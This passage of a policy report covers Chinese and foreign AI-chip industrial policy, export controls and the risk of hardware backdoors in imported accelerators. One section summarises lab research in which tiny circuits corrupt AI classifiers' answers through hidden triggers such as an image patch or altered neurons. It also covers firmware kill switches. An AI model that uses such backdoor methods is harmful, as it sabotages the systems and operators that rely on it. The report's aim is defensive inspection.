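| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

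Huawei's chairman Eric Xu has said that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that there are no sales figures to support this.

A market share can rise without any increase in production. If Chinese companies had sold 66 accelerators in 2025 and foreign companies 34, the Chinese share would have been 66%. If foreign sales then fell by about half and Chinese sales stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise to the 79% that TrendForce forecasts. Chinese production did grow, but the percentages don't show by how much.

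They also don't show who made the parts. An Ascend 910C counts as Chinese even if TSMC made its logic dies and Samsung made its memory. Some chips may be more fully domestic. According to Ma, the Chinese company MetaX says it makes its C600 with an entirely domestic process and began mass production in May 2026, but that doesn't show how many it makes or how fast the chips are.

A large share also doesn't mean that customers can get what they need. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home. In *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, Li (2026) names Huawei's limited capacity and software as reasons AI companies are designing their own chips. If those companies use the same Chinese foundries and memory makers, their chips will partly replace Ascends instead of adding to the national supply.

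The share also depends on American policy. The United States approved roughly 880,000 accelerators for China. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so if all of these had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched the computing power of Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. The Chinese share of the market would then have been much lower, even if Chinese factories had made just as many accelerators.

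## Paying for production and securing buyers

American export policy is only one reason Chinese accelerators sell well at home. The Chinese government also pays for factories and pushes companies to buy the chips those factories make. Most other governments have concentrated on paying for factories, and several of those factories now have too few customers.

### Capital subsidies

An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars before it sells anything, and its machines lose much of their value within about five years. Private investors rarely take that risk on a newcomer. Governments use capital subsidies to cover part of the cost through grants, loan guarantees or share purchases, hoping that sales will eventually pay for the next factory.

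Japan's support for the 2 nm start-up Rapidus uses all three. Research and development aid totals 2.354 trillion yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The government has also bought shares, bringing its total support to 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The table's figures for planned support come from two Jiji Press articles, *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026) and *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus* (2026).

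| Support for Rapidus | Billion yen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development aid | 2,354 | Approved |
| Further aid | 300 | Under consideration |
| Government shareholding | 250 | Invested |
| Further shares | 400 | Planned through fiscal 2029 |
| Guarantees on bank loans | About 1,600 | Planned |
| Total | About 4,900 | |

The total is about $31 billion at April's exchange rate, although the guarantees cost nothing unless Rapidus fails to repay its banks. The shares also help Rapidus borrow, because shareholders bear a company's losses before lenders do, and banks therefore lend more readily to a company with more share capital. The state agency NEDO approves the research plan and budget for the fiscal year, as it did in April (Design & Reuse's *NEDO Approves Rapidus' FY2026 Plan and Budget for 2nm Semiconductor Projects* (2026)), and this approval step gives the government a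 chance to stop paying.

Rapidus says it is on schedule to start volume production between October 2027 and March 2028. It still has to find customers. In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips, but Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an investor who says the biggest question is still "who will actually fill the fab". An executive at one potential customer, which already uses TSMC, fears that TSMC wouldn't take his company back if it moved to Rapidus and the chips didn't work out.

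Unused capacity makes each wafer much more expensive. Suppose a factory's machines lose $4 billion in value a year and it can process 300,000 wafers a year (both invented figures). The machines then add about $13,000 to the cost of each wafer when the factory is full, and about $27,000 when it is half full. The first sign of failure is therefore likely to be that the government keeps adding money while orders stay low. This will appear in the accounts only after most of the money has been spent.

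China has spent much more. Its main state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, opened a third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), according to Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). That is about as much as the first two phases combined. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The New York Times, puts all Chinese state investment in the effort at over $150 billion. In 2014, China set a goal of building every part of the supply chain at home by 2030.

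The money helped to build SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which make and sell chips. Some other state money was lost. In Wuhan, local officials backed a company called HSMC, which promised a 128-billion-yuan factory for 14 and 7 nm chips. HSMC hired a famous former TSMC executive and bought a lithography machine from ASML, then pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The company collapsed without producing any chips.

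### The EU Chips Act and its successor

The European Union spreads chip funding across many governments and projects. Its Chips Act, in force since September 2023, planned for at least €43 billion in policy-driven investment, and companies were expected to invest about as much. The main target was for the EU to produce 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the Act is very unlikely to be enough. The auditors cite the European Commission's forecast of 11.7% for 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022 according to EUbusiness. The Commission controls only about a tenth of the public money, has no power to coordinate what member states spend, and has incomplete information on what they have spent. The auditors add that the Commission wrote the Act in a hurry, without properly working out why a similar strategy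 from 2013 had failed. Under that strategy, European capacity grew by 63% in a decade, but Europe's share of world capacity still fell because capacity elsewhere grew faster.

A rough calculation suggests that the target was unrealistic. World chip sales were about $700 billion in 2025, and the Commission cites a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. If European companies have about 10% of sales today, they would have to more than double their sales by 2030 just to keep that share. Reaching 20% would mean growing from $70 billion to $320 billion in five years.

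The Act has produced some factories. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* credits it with €52 billion of investment and 16,000 direct jobs, or more than €3 million per direct job. But much of the planned investment depended on a few big projects. In 2024 Intel postponed its €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, which was the first sign of failure in Europe. It cancelled the factory in 2025, although Germany had offered nearly €10 billion in aid.

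The European Commission proposed a replacement in June 2026. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission admits that the loss or delay of major projects means Europe's independence "has not yet materially improved". The new version puts more weight on finding buyers. Public authorities could consider security of supply as well as price when they buy equipment for critical infrastructure, and new AI data centres are supposed to create demand for European chips. The top-priority project is a factory that combines a leading-edge process with advanced packaging and could make AI chips. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033, by which time Rapidus, if all goes well, will have been selling chips for several years.

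### Hosting a foreign foundry

A government can instead pay for local production by a foreign company that already has a working process and customers. The country gets jobs and trained engineers, but the company keeps control of the technology.

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies, and the government aimed for about 20% of the world's most advanced logic chips to be made in the US by 2030. TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion, about 4% of the $165 billion it later planned to invest in Arizona. A tax credit for factories and machines is worth far more than the grant. It originally covered 25% of their cost and now covers 35%.

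TSMC's first Arizona factory is in volume production, while Intel, which won a larger grant, has postponed its new Ohio factory from 2025 to at least 2030. Both companies received public money, but TSMC also had customers such as Apple and Nvidia waiting for its chips.

The United States still lacks part of what it paid for. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's government also wants TSMC to keep its newest process at home. A host country should watch which steps stay abroad. If the plan for local packaging or the next process keeps being delayed, the host has paid for a branch factory that can't finish an accelerator without its parent company.

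India has chosen a mixed approach, in which an Indian company owns the factory and licenses a foreign process. The India Semiconductor Mission, launched in 2021 with 760 billion rupees (then about $10 billion), pays up to half the cost of an approved project. Tata's factory in Gujarat will cost 910 billion rupees, so paying half would use 60% of the programme's budget. Tata plans to make up to 50,000 wafers a month there at 28 nm. Most of the other projects approved by August 2025 package and test chips, which is cheaper and easier to learn than making them.

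An earlier Indian plan failed at the first step, which was finding a technology partner. Foxconn and the mining company Vedanta announced a $19.5 billion chip venture in 2022, but neither had run a chip factory, and they struggled to find a company that would supply the manufacturing process. Foxconn pulled out in 2023. The lack of a technology partner is the earliest warning that a hosted or licensed factory may fail, and the government loses almost no money if it waits for a partner to sign before it pays.

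### Supporting chip designers

Designing an accelerator is far cheaper than building a factory, so many more countries can afford to support design. The state usually pays for research, design software and test chips, with no guarantee that a foundry will make the design or that anyone will buy it.

South Korea is unusually well placed for this because it has Samsung's foundry and makes most of the world's HBM. In 2023 the government planned to spend about 800 billion won by 2030 and raise the share of Korean AI chips in the country's data centres from almost nothing to 80%. Two start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, now sell accelerators. Rebellions makes its newest one at Samsung, while FuriosaAI uses TSMC and Korean memory. LG's AI research division adopted FuriosaAI's chip in 2025 after seven months of testing.

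The target of 80% looks out of reach, though. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government's own projects. The first sign of trouble for chip designers is that their chips pass their tests, but large buyers, including the state that paid for them, still order other chips.

The Russian companies Baikal Electronics and MCST designed processors that TSMC manufactured, but TSMC stopped deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian factories could make chips only at about 90 nm and above, which was far too coarse for those designs. A draft plan from 2022 called for about 3.2 trillion roubles of spending and a 28 nm process by 2030. The first lithography machine that Russia has completed since then prints features of 350 nm, which was standard in the mid-1990s. The newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that about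 half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective.

### Guaranteed purchases

A government can promise to buy domestic accelerators, which gives their makers the early customers they need to improve. The makers can also borrow against the orders.

China has drafted the largest scheme of this kind. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a national network of AI data centres, to be built over five years with 80% Chinese technology. The plan would cost an average of $59 billion a year, more than the third phase of the Big Fund. Much of that would pay for buildings and power, and the plan is still a draft. But even a third of the spending would give Huawei and its Chinese rivals a very large guaranteed market.

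If SMIC and CXMT are already producing at full capacity, guaranteed demand can't increase supply and mostly raises prices, as the memory shortage raised the price of Huawei's 950DT. A guaranteed buyer also gives the seller less reason to improve. A government could reduce that problem by paying for the work accelerators do, such as serving tokens to users, instead of for each accelerator delivered.

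Requests for exceptions are an early sign that buyers don't want the product. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, based on a Reuters investigation, lists Chinese projects whose plans name restricted Nvidia chips. A subsidiary of the state-owned engineering group Sinomach won a contract linked to one of them, and a government prospectus in Jilin described another that would mix H100s with Chinese chips. It isn't clear how many of these chips arrived, but state-owned companies and local officials were planning to use Nvidia chips while Beijing was telling companies to buy Chinese ones.

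### Limits on imports

A government can also make foreign chips harder to buy. This costs the treasury nothing and shifts spending from foreign companies to domestic ones.

China rarely uses a published ban to steer buyers away from foreign chips. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns about the H20, and moved to exclude foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres. It also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. By Epoch AI's measure, those H200s have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

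Informal pressure is easy to reverse, and Beijing has reversed some of it. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the government was set to allow limited H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The relaxation is good evidence that the policy was failing, since AI companies couldn't train their models on the chips domestic suppliers could deliver.

Sources disagree on how far the pressure has pushed Nvidia out of China. Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero in late 2025, down from 95% in 2022, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates Nvidia's share at 55% for 2025 as a whole, while according to TrendForce figures cited by Deng, all foreign suppliers together accounted for only 34% of AI servers. Nvidia may have been describing new sales at the time, and it had a reason to choose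 a dramatic number because it was lobbying Washington for permission to sell more. The other two figures are estimates of slightly different markets. A planner who used any one of the three to measure independence could be far off.

Firms can also get around import limits by renting computing power abroad. Hutong estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Import limits work better where domestic products come closer to matching foreign ones. China banned the American memory maker Micron from its critical infrastructure in 2023, and two years later Micron decided to leave the Chinese server chip market.

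### Rules favouring domestic tools

Toolmakers have a similar problem. An unproven etching machine could ruin thousands of wafers, so factory managers buy from Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, and domestic toolmakers don't get the production data they need to improve.

Reuters reported in December 2025, in an article carried by Daily Sabah, that China now requires chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. The government hasn't published this requirement. Officials usually reject applications below the threshold, but they relax it for advanced production lines because China doesn't yet make some of the necessary tools. They eventually want all of the equipment to be Chinese.

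The results for chipmaking tools are better than for accelerators. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was testing its etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm line, and its revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025. Analysts estimate that China is about 50% self-sufficient in machines that clean wafers and strip off the light-sensitive coating. One source told Hindustan Times that Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, also helped with Hua Hong's 7 nm project.

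Lithography is harder. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but the orders totaled 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) each. One modern immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so nearly all of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

A rule like this can fail unnoticed, because a factory may install domestic machines to meet the quota and then run its valuable wafers through foreign ones. Measuring yield or output per machine would reveal this sooner than counting the machines bought.

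### The dispute over export controls

Jensen Huang and other critics of American export controls think the controls help Chinese rivals by protecting their home market. Supporters of the controls reply that a company can't benefit from a protected market if it lacks the machines to make the product.

Chinese toolmakers are the critics' best example. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and wouldn't give Chinese firms a chance, but that this changed with the 2023 controls. Naura learned to make a replacement for the part that holds wafers in place in Lam Research's machines, because Lam could no longer service the machines. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 or 2021.

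The November 2026 rule on rented computing is now having a similar effect on accelerators. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs give China "a window period to grow ourselves".

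But Tencent may have trouble spending the money. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips. At 250,000 yuan each, half of that would buy about 60,000 950DTs, almost a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and an analyst at Maybank says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards 28 and 40 nm processes, so more of those designers will be competing for SMIC's wafers.

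The supporters' strongest evidence is how much computing power China has lost or failed to build. Antena 3 reports that Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress expects Chinese firms to make about 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as foreign firms do. Before the November rule, his institute expected the computing power that Chinese firms could rent abroad to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. If the rule stops that growth, China will lose about twice Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The AI company Moonshot has warned that it may need more than a year between major releases instead of six months.

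The controls would give domestic chipmakers a larger share of Chinese cloud providers' AI spending, but they may also reduce the total. Sources told Reuters that they expect the providers' overall AI investment to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

The effect of US export controls on China's shift to domestic chips is hard to separate from the effect of China's own policies. China set its goal of self-sufficiency eight years before the first broad controls, its 50% tool rule applies even where foreign tools are still on sale, and it chose on its own to keep out 600,000 H200s. Some of the substitution that critics attribute to the controls would therefore have happened anyway. Russia, by comparison, lost its foreign foundry almost overnight and still makes nothing close to its old processors. A closed market seems to help only if a country already has capable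 engineers, large customers and factories that nearly work.

The controls on tools and memory are probably slowing China's accelerator production a lot, at least for the next few years, while speeding up its toolmakers' progress. The effect of the controls on accelerators is harder to judge. They hurt Chinese AI companies immediately, but they also send money to Huawei, which can't yet use it to make many more chips. If Chinese tools become good enough to expand SMIC and CXMT without foreign help, that money will matter much more, and the critics' case will be stronger than it is now.

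### Reading an announcement

Governments and companies announce chip projects years before anyone can use the chips. Four questions, in order, help to judge how far a project has got:

1. **Are the tools installed?** A signed agreement or a finished building isn't enough. Even one famous machine proves little, as HSMC showed.
2. **Has the factory started customers' wafers?** Test wafers don't count. Ask for the number started each month, and whether customers are paying for them.
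3. **Has it sold working chips?** As with CXMT's memory, ask how many passed the customer's own tests.
4. **Do buyers return without being told to?** The best evidence is a second, larger order from a company that could have bought a foreign chip.

Tata had not yet settled the first question by the time India expected its factory to be making chips. Rapidus has a pilot line but has not yet proven that it can meet the second. Huawei easily meets the first three, but the fourth is hard to judge because the US and Chinese governments both restrict what its customers could buy instead. LG's purchase of FuriosaAI's accelerator was much smaller, but it is better evidence on the fourth question because LG could have bought Nvidia's.

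## What could be hidden in an imported accelerator

A country that can't yet make enough accelerators will keep using foreign ones. Someone could have altered these chips at any point between the designer's office and the data centre, so an inspector needs a list of what to look for.

### Backdoors and ordinary flaws

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that usually stays inactive until triggered. It can open a backdoor or sabotage the chip. Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, distinguishes backdoors from ordinary flaws mainly by intent. Spectre and Meltdown, for example, were weaknesses in several companies' processors that let programs read memory they were not allowed to access. They resulted from techniques designers used to make processors faster, though a security specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* notes that some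 people may insist they were backdoors.

An inspector can rarely prove from a chip that a weakness was deliberate, and an attacker can make a backdoor look like a mistake. The difference still matters for the repair, because the maker's patch solves the problem if the weakness was an honest mistake but could contain another weakness if the maker planted the first one.

Manufacturers also openly build remote control into their products. John Deere can disable tractors that owners report stolen. Intel's Management Engine, a small separate computer in nearly all its chipsets since 2008, can access memory and the network and keeps running when the machine is off. Intel says it isn't a backdoor, while Sahu thinks both examples can count as one. An inspector should list such functions too, because a declared off switch can stop a data centre as effectively as a secret one.

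### Points of entry and effects

The first table crosses seven points of entry with four effects.

| Point of entry | Who could do it | Leak data | Corrupt results | Disable the device | Report its location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company, a rogue engineer, or a government that compels the company | Hidden circuit copies keys or model data | Hidden circuit changes selected numbers | Built-in off switch | Chip answers location queries |
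| Licensed blocks | The block's vendor | Block copies the data passing through it | Block changes that data | Block stops working | Only through a block that handles communication |
| Foundry | Someone who can change the masks or the process | Possible, but hard to get the data out | Small added circuit | Added circuit, or wires that fail early | Unlikely |
| Packaging and final testing | The assembly company | Altered interposer copies traffic between dies | Swapped die | Swapped die or weak joints | Unlikely without an extra part |
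| Board | The server maker or a parts supplier | Extra chip reads traffic | Extra chip changes traffic | Extra chip cuts the power | Extra chip uses the network or a radio |
| Firmware | The maker, or a thief with its signing key | Firmware sends data over the network | Firmware changes how the chip calculates | Firmware refuses to start the chip | Firmware reports a network address |
| Transport | Anyone who handles the shipment | Swapped board or controller | Swapped board or controller | Damaged or swapped parts | Tracker hidden in the equipment |

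How the trigger arrives and how data leaves depend mostly on the effect:

| Effect | How a trigger could arrive | What has to leave the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | A network message, an update, or none if the leak is constant | The stolen data, through the network or hidden in normal output |
| Corrupting results | A special pattern in the input, or a count of operations | Nothing |
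| Disabling the device | A date, a command, or the absence of an expected renewal | Nothing |
| Reporting location | A query, or a timer | A short reply, by network or radio |

Tampering with the design is probably easier than tampering at the foundry. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that a Trojan is much easier to insert during design, which he compares to writing software. Sahu reports a general view that the foundry is harder to attack because the attacker needs access to so many processes. Someone who compromises the design software could add circuits without the designers noticing, so a country that designs its own accelerator with imported tools still has this risk.

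Stealing data is harder than it looks in the table. An accelerator usually reaches the outside world only through the server's processors and network cards, so a Trojan inside it needs help from another component or from software. A secret channel may also be very slow. At a hypothetical 1,000 bits a second, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, while stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. Keys are therefore a more realistic target for a slow leak, and a thief with the right key may be able to get the model some other way.

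A compromised accelerator can corrupt results without sending any data out, and the trigger can arrive in ordinary user input. If a data centre runs a public chatbot, anyone can type a prompt that contains the trigger, even if the operator blocks every other connection. A timer that disables the accelerators on a certain date needs no connection. Cutting a cluster off from the internet therefore helps most against leaks and location reporting, and much less against sabotage.

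### Two laboratory attacks on AI hardware

Researchers have built Trojans for AI accelerators, though not for the kind used in data centres. In *Evil from Within*, presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from the American company Xilinx. They ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and used it to recognise traffic signs.

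An accelerator like this can't hold a whole model at once, so it keeps loading the model's parameters from memory. The Trojan recognised certain loads and replaced 30 parameters with altered ones. When a stop sign had a patch covering 6.25% of the image, the system classified it as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as without the Trojan. The Trojan made the circuit only 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. The model stored outside the accelerator never changed, so checking the model file would not have revealed the attack.

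The attacker needs access twice, though, first to add the Trojan before or during manufacturing, and later to copy the model from a working device and load the altered parameters. Warnecke and colleagues loaded them by reconfiguring the FPGA. On a manufactured chip, an attacker would need a hidden way to load them, which the experiment didn't test. The group argues that the attack would carry over easily to manufactured chips such as Google's TPU.

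In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues split the attack between the model and the hardware. They altered one to three neurons in an image classifier to produce unusually high values when a small square appeared in a picture. On clean hardware, the altered model still classified such pictures correctly, and two tools for finding tampered models never flagged it. On the altered hardware, one small circuit detected the high values and another forced the attacker's chosen answer.

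The one-neuron version worked every time on four standard image datasets, and the three-neuron version worked 93–100% of the time. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by up to about 3 percentage points.

Nobody manufactured a HAMLOCK chip. Design software for an old 45 nm process estimated the extra area at 0.1% or less. The estimated extra power was mostly below 0.05%, but it reached 3.4% in one design. Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable, but they only argued that hardware tests would miss it and didn't run any. One of them, Swarup Bhunia, sounds less certain in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, where he says that checking the finished silicon and monitoring the model while it runs could be an effective defence.

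HAMLOCK is aimed at small custom chips for devices such as cars, and the paper excludes GPUs. A GPU spreads each model over thousands of similar circuits, so a Trojan in a few of them might never handle the right neurons. For accelerators that run many models, Amgain and colleagues suggest that the attacker's own software could send the right calculations to the altered circuits. This matters to importers because a buyer of Nvidia's GPUs normally gets both the chips and the CUDA software from Nvidia. However, the attack also needs altered neurons in the model, and an operator who trained the model can check that its file hasn't changed.

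Neither group attacked a language model. Bhunia expects the detection part of HAMLOCK to work on language models too, and his group is now developing attacks on them. So far, the experiments are good evidence that a tiny circuit can corrupt an AI system's answers, but only weak evidence of how hard this would be to do in a GPU that runs a chatbot.

### Documented, disputed and unproven cases

The best-documented case of hidden access in a chip involves a contactless card. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found a hidden key in cards from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that are compatible with MIFARE Classic, a common type for hotel and office doors. Every card of that model accepts the same key, so someone who knows it can copy a card after a few minutes near it. Fudan may have added the key for testing or for something worse, but it gives the same access in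 either case. The model had been on sale for about four years before anyone reported the key, even though a card is far simpler than an accelerator.

Sahu also lists counterfeit Cisco routers with backdoors, from around 2008, among the few reported cases. Counterfeit accelerators are a risk too, particularly for a country that buys from smugglers or unofficial dealers.

In the disputed cases, people agree that a function exists but disagree about what it is for. Examples include Intel's Management Engine and an FPGA used in military equipment. Amgain and colleagues count the FPGA as a documented silicon backdoor, but its maker, Microsemi, said in 2012 that the researchers who reported it had found an internal test function that was disabled in every chip the company shipped.

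Such disputes are common because complex chips need test modes. According to Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity, everything is open in a chip's manufacturing mode and locked down in its production mode. An adversary who can switch manufacturing mode back on has a backdoor, even if nobody planned one. Christopher Tarnovsky did something similar in 2010 when he forced a smartcard's security chip into an insecure state.

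Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro is unproven. Bloomberg said the boards had reached dozens of companies, including Apple and Amazon. The companies strongly denied it, and Sahu wrote in 2024 that no definitive evidence had emerged. A single altered board could have shown that chips were planted. The alleged victims might prefer to keep quiet, but there were dozens of them, so the fact that no such board has surfaced counts against the story.

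### The H20 dispute

The best-known allegation about an AI accelerator concerns Nvidia's H20, a GPU designed for China to stay within US export limits. In mid-2025 the Trump administration lifted an effective ban on selling it. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive posts.

Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. The regulator told the company to explain the "backdoor security risks" in H20s sold to China and submit supporting documents. In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it gave two grounds:

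- US lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking and location functions before export.
- American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

The first ground was accurate. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that the White House's AI Action Plan had also just recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". The word "existing" gave the regulator a fair reason to ask what the H20 could already do.

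But the statement contained no technical evidence. The regulator didn't identify a circuit or firmware version, or describe a test in which anyone had tracked an H20 or turned one off. Its second ground was at most a claim that Nvidia could build such functions, which is different from finding one in a chip on sale in China.

The summons had little legal force. Geopolitechs explains that a summons normally isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and that the likely fines for a company were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review, which the regulator hadn't opened into Nvidia, would have been much more serious. The review that led to the 2023 ban on Micron took less than eight weeks.

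An Nvidia spokesperson immediately denied the allegation, saying that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from early August, argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any secret switch. It cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in that system that could have let others tamper with it.

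This is a good argument against building kill switches, but it doesn't prove that the H20 has none. The post offers no test results for the chip. Nvidia also distinguishes hardware backdoors from optional software that customers control, so its denial doesn't cover every way of locating or managing a GPU.

That distinction has since become less reassuring for customers. By December 2026 Nvidia had said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times. This shows that the regulator was right to expect American pressure for tracking, but an announced tool isn't a secret backdoor, nor is it evidence about H20s sold the year before.

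Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that official notices discouraged using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Chinese companies still kept using the H20s they had.

Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter before it halted H200 deliveries in November 2026. The analyst Chen Jing said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* that existing H20s and H200s could keep Chinese companies' current operations running for another 6 to 12 months.

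About 16 months after the summons, a Chinese analyst who expected no new supplies was still counting on the H20. The companies may have thought the allegation was weak, or they may have believed it but had no replacement for the chips. We therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether the H20 contains a backdoor. On the public evidence, the allegation is unproven, like the one about Supermicro.

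### Altered silicon compared with altered firmware

Altered silicon seems a remote risk compared with altered firmware. A malicious circuit stays in every chip made from the same masks, where any buyer might find it years later, and the maker can't remove it. A company whose chips turned out to contain one could lose most of its foreign customers. If it sold the same chips at home, it would also have exposed its own country's data centres. This last point applies less to the H20, which Nvidia made for China.

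Firmware gives an attacker more choice of target and timing. The maker can send a malicious update to one customer during a crisis, replace it a week later and call it a bug if anyone notices. Signature checks protect a device from other attackers, but the maker can sign its own malicious update. A government could therefore order the maker to disable another country's accelerators through an update, even if it had planned nothing when the chip was designed.

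A two-stage attack avoids some of these disadvantages of silicon. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could put the same dormant Trojan in every device and later load the harmful part only into chosen ones. But the attacker would need a way to deliver that part, which would often be the same update channel that a firmware attack uses.

Those who dispute that silicon attacks are a remote threat usually argue that the absence of known cases proves little. Sahu gives several reasons why cases might not become public, including that Trojans can stay dormant for years and that companies don't like to disclose what they find. John Hallman of Siemens' chip design software business told Semiconductor Engineering that there are "no documented cases" in the open of someone maliciously implanting an exploitable backdoor, but he called this the "party line". Hicks's laboratory has built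 Trojans whose triggers depend on tiny electrical differences between systems, so a trigger that works on one system may fail on another.

The absence of publicly reported backdoors is stronger evidence that none exist if someone would probably have found and published a real one. Suppose a planner starts with a 10% suspicion that a certain chip contains a backdoor. If a real one would have become public 90% of the time, the lack of a report should reduce that suspicion to about 1%. If it would have become public only 20% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 8%. These percentages are invented, but altered silicon is probably closer to the second case. Firmware is probably in between, since researchers can sometimes extract and analyse it, although makers often encrypt it.

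A lack of reports of altered silicon is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, but an attacker who controls the updates still has little reason to take the extra risk of altering the silicon. For an ordinary commercial data centre, an inspector should start with the firmware, the remote-management controller and the process for installing updates.

The order could change for an isolated military cluster. If its operator freezes the firmware and blocks outside connections, a firmware attack becomes much harder, and a dormant circuit with a timer becomes more attractive to an enemy who planned years ahead. Such a cluster may also have few enough accelerators for its owner to inspect the silicon much more closely.

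## Setting purchase conditions and tracing the supply chain

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. After that, the supplier has little reason to hand over source code or explain where a part came from. The table lists six conditions worth asking for.

| Condition | What it helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A record of who designed, made, packaged and tested each part | Counterfeits and unannounced changes of supplier | A dishonest supplier can write a false record |
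| Access to firmware source code and design documents | Backdoors and mistakes in the firmware | The device may run different code |
| The buyer's approval of every update | A malicious update during a crisis | Security fixes arrive later |
| Spare parts delivered with the order | A later cut-off, and altered replacements | The buyer pays years before it needs them |
| Sealed transport | Tampering on the way | The factory may have shipped altered hardware |
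| The right to destroy samples in testing | Altered silicon | The other units may differ from the samples |

A contract can't stop the supplier's government from forbidding deliveries or ordering a malicious update. In a crisis, the buyer can therefore rely only on what it already holds, such as copies of the firmware and spare parts, which the seller can't alter after delivery. If 3% of accelerators fail each year (an assumed rate), a buyer of 10,000 needs about 1,500 spares for five years. At $40,000 each, they would add $60 million to a $400 million order.

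The buyer should ask for the same firmware updates that other customers get. It can then compare its copies with theirs, which would reveal a version made only for one country. The buyer still can't write its own updates, because only the maker can sign them.

US intelligence staff have intercepted network equipment in transit, added implants and sent it on to the customer, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Numbered seals help if the factory sends the numbers and photographs separately from the shipment. Picking units at random from the seller's general stock is better, since an attacker doesn't know which boxes the buyer will choose, but this rarely works for racks built to order.

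Destroying 20 sample accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $800,000, or 0.2% of the same order. The contract should let the buyer pick the samples and send them to an outside laboratory, because licence terms may forbid taking a product apart to study it.

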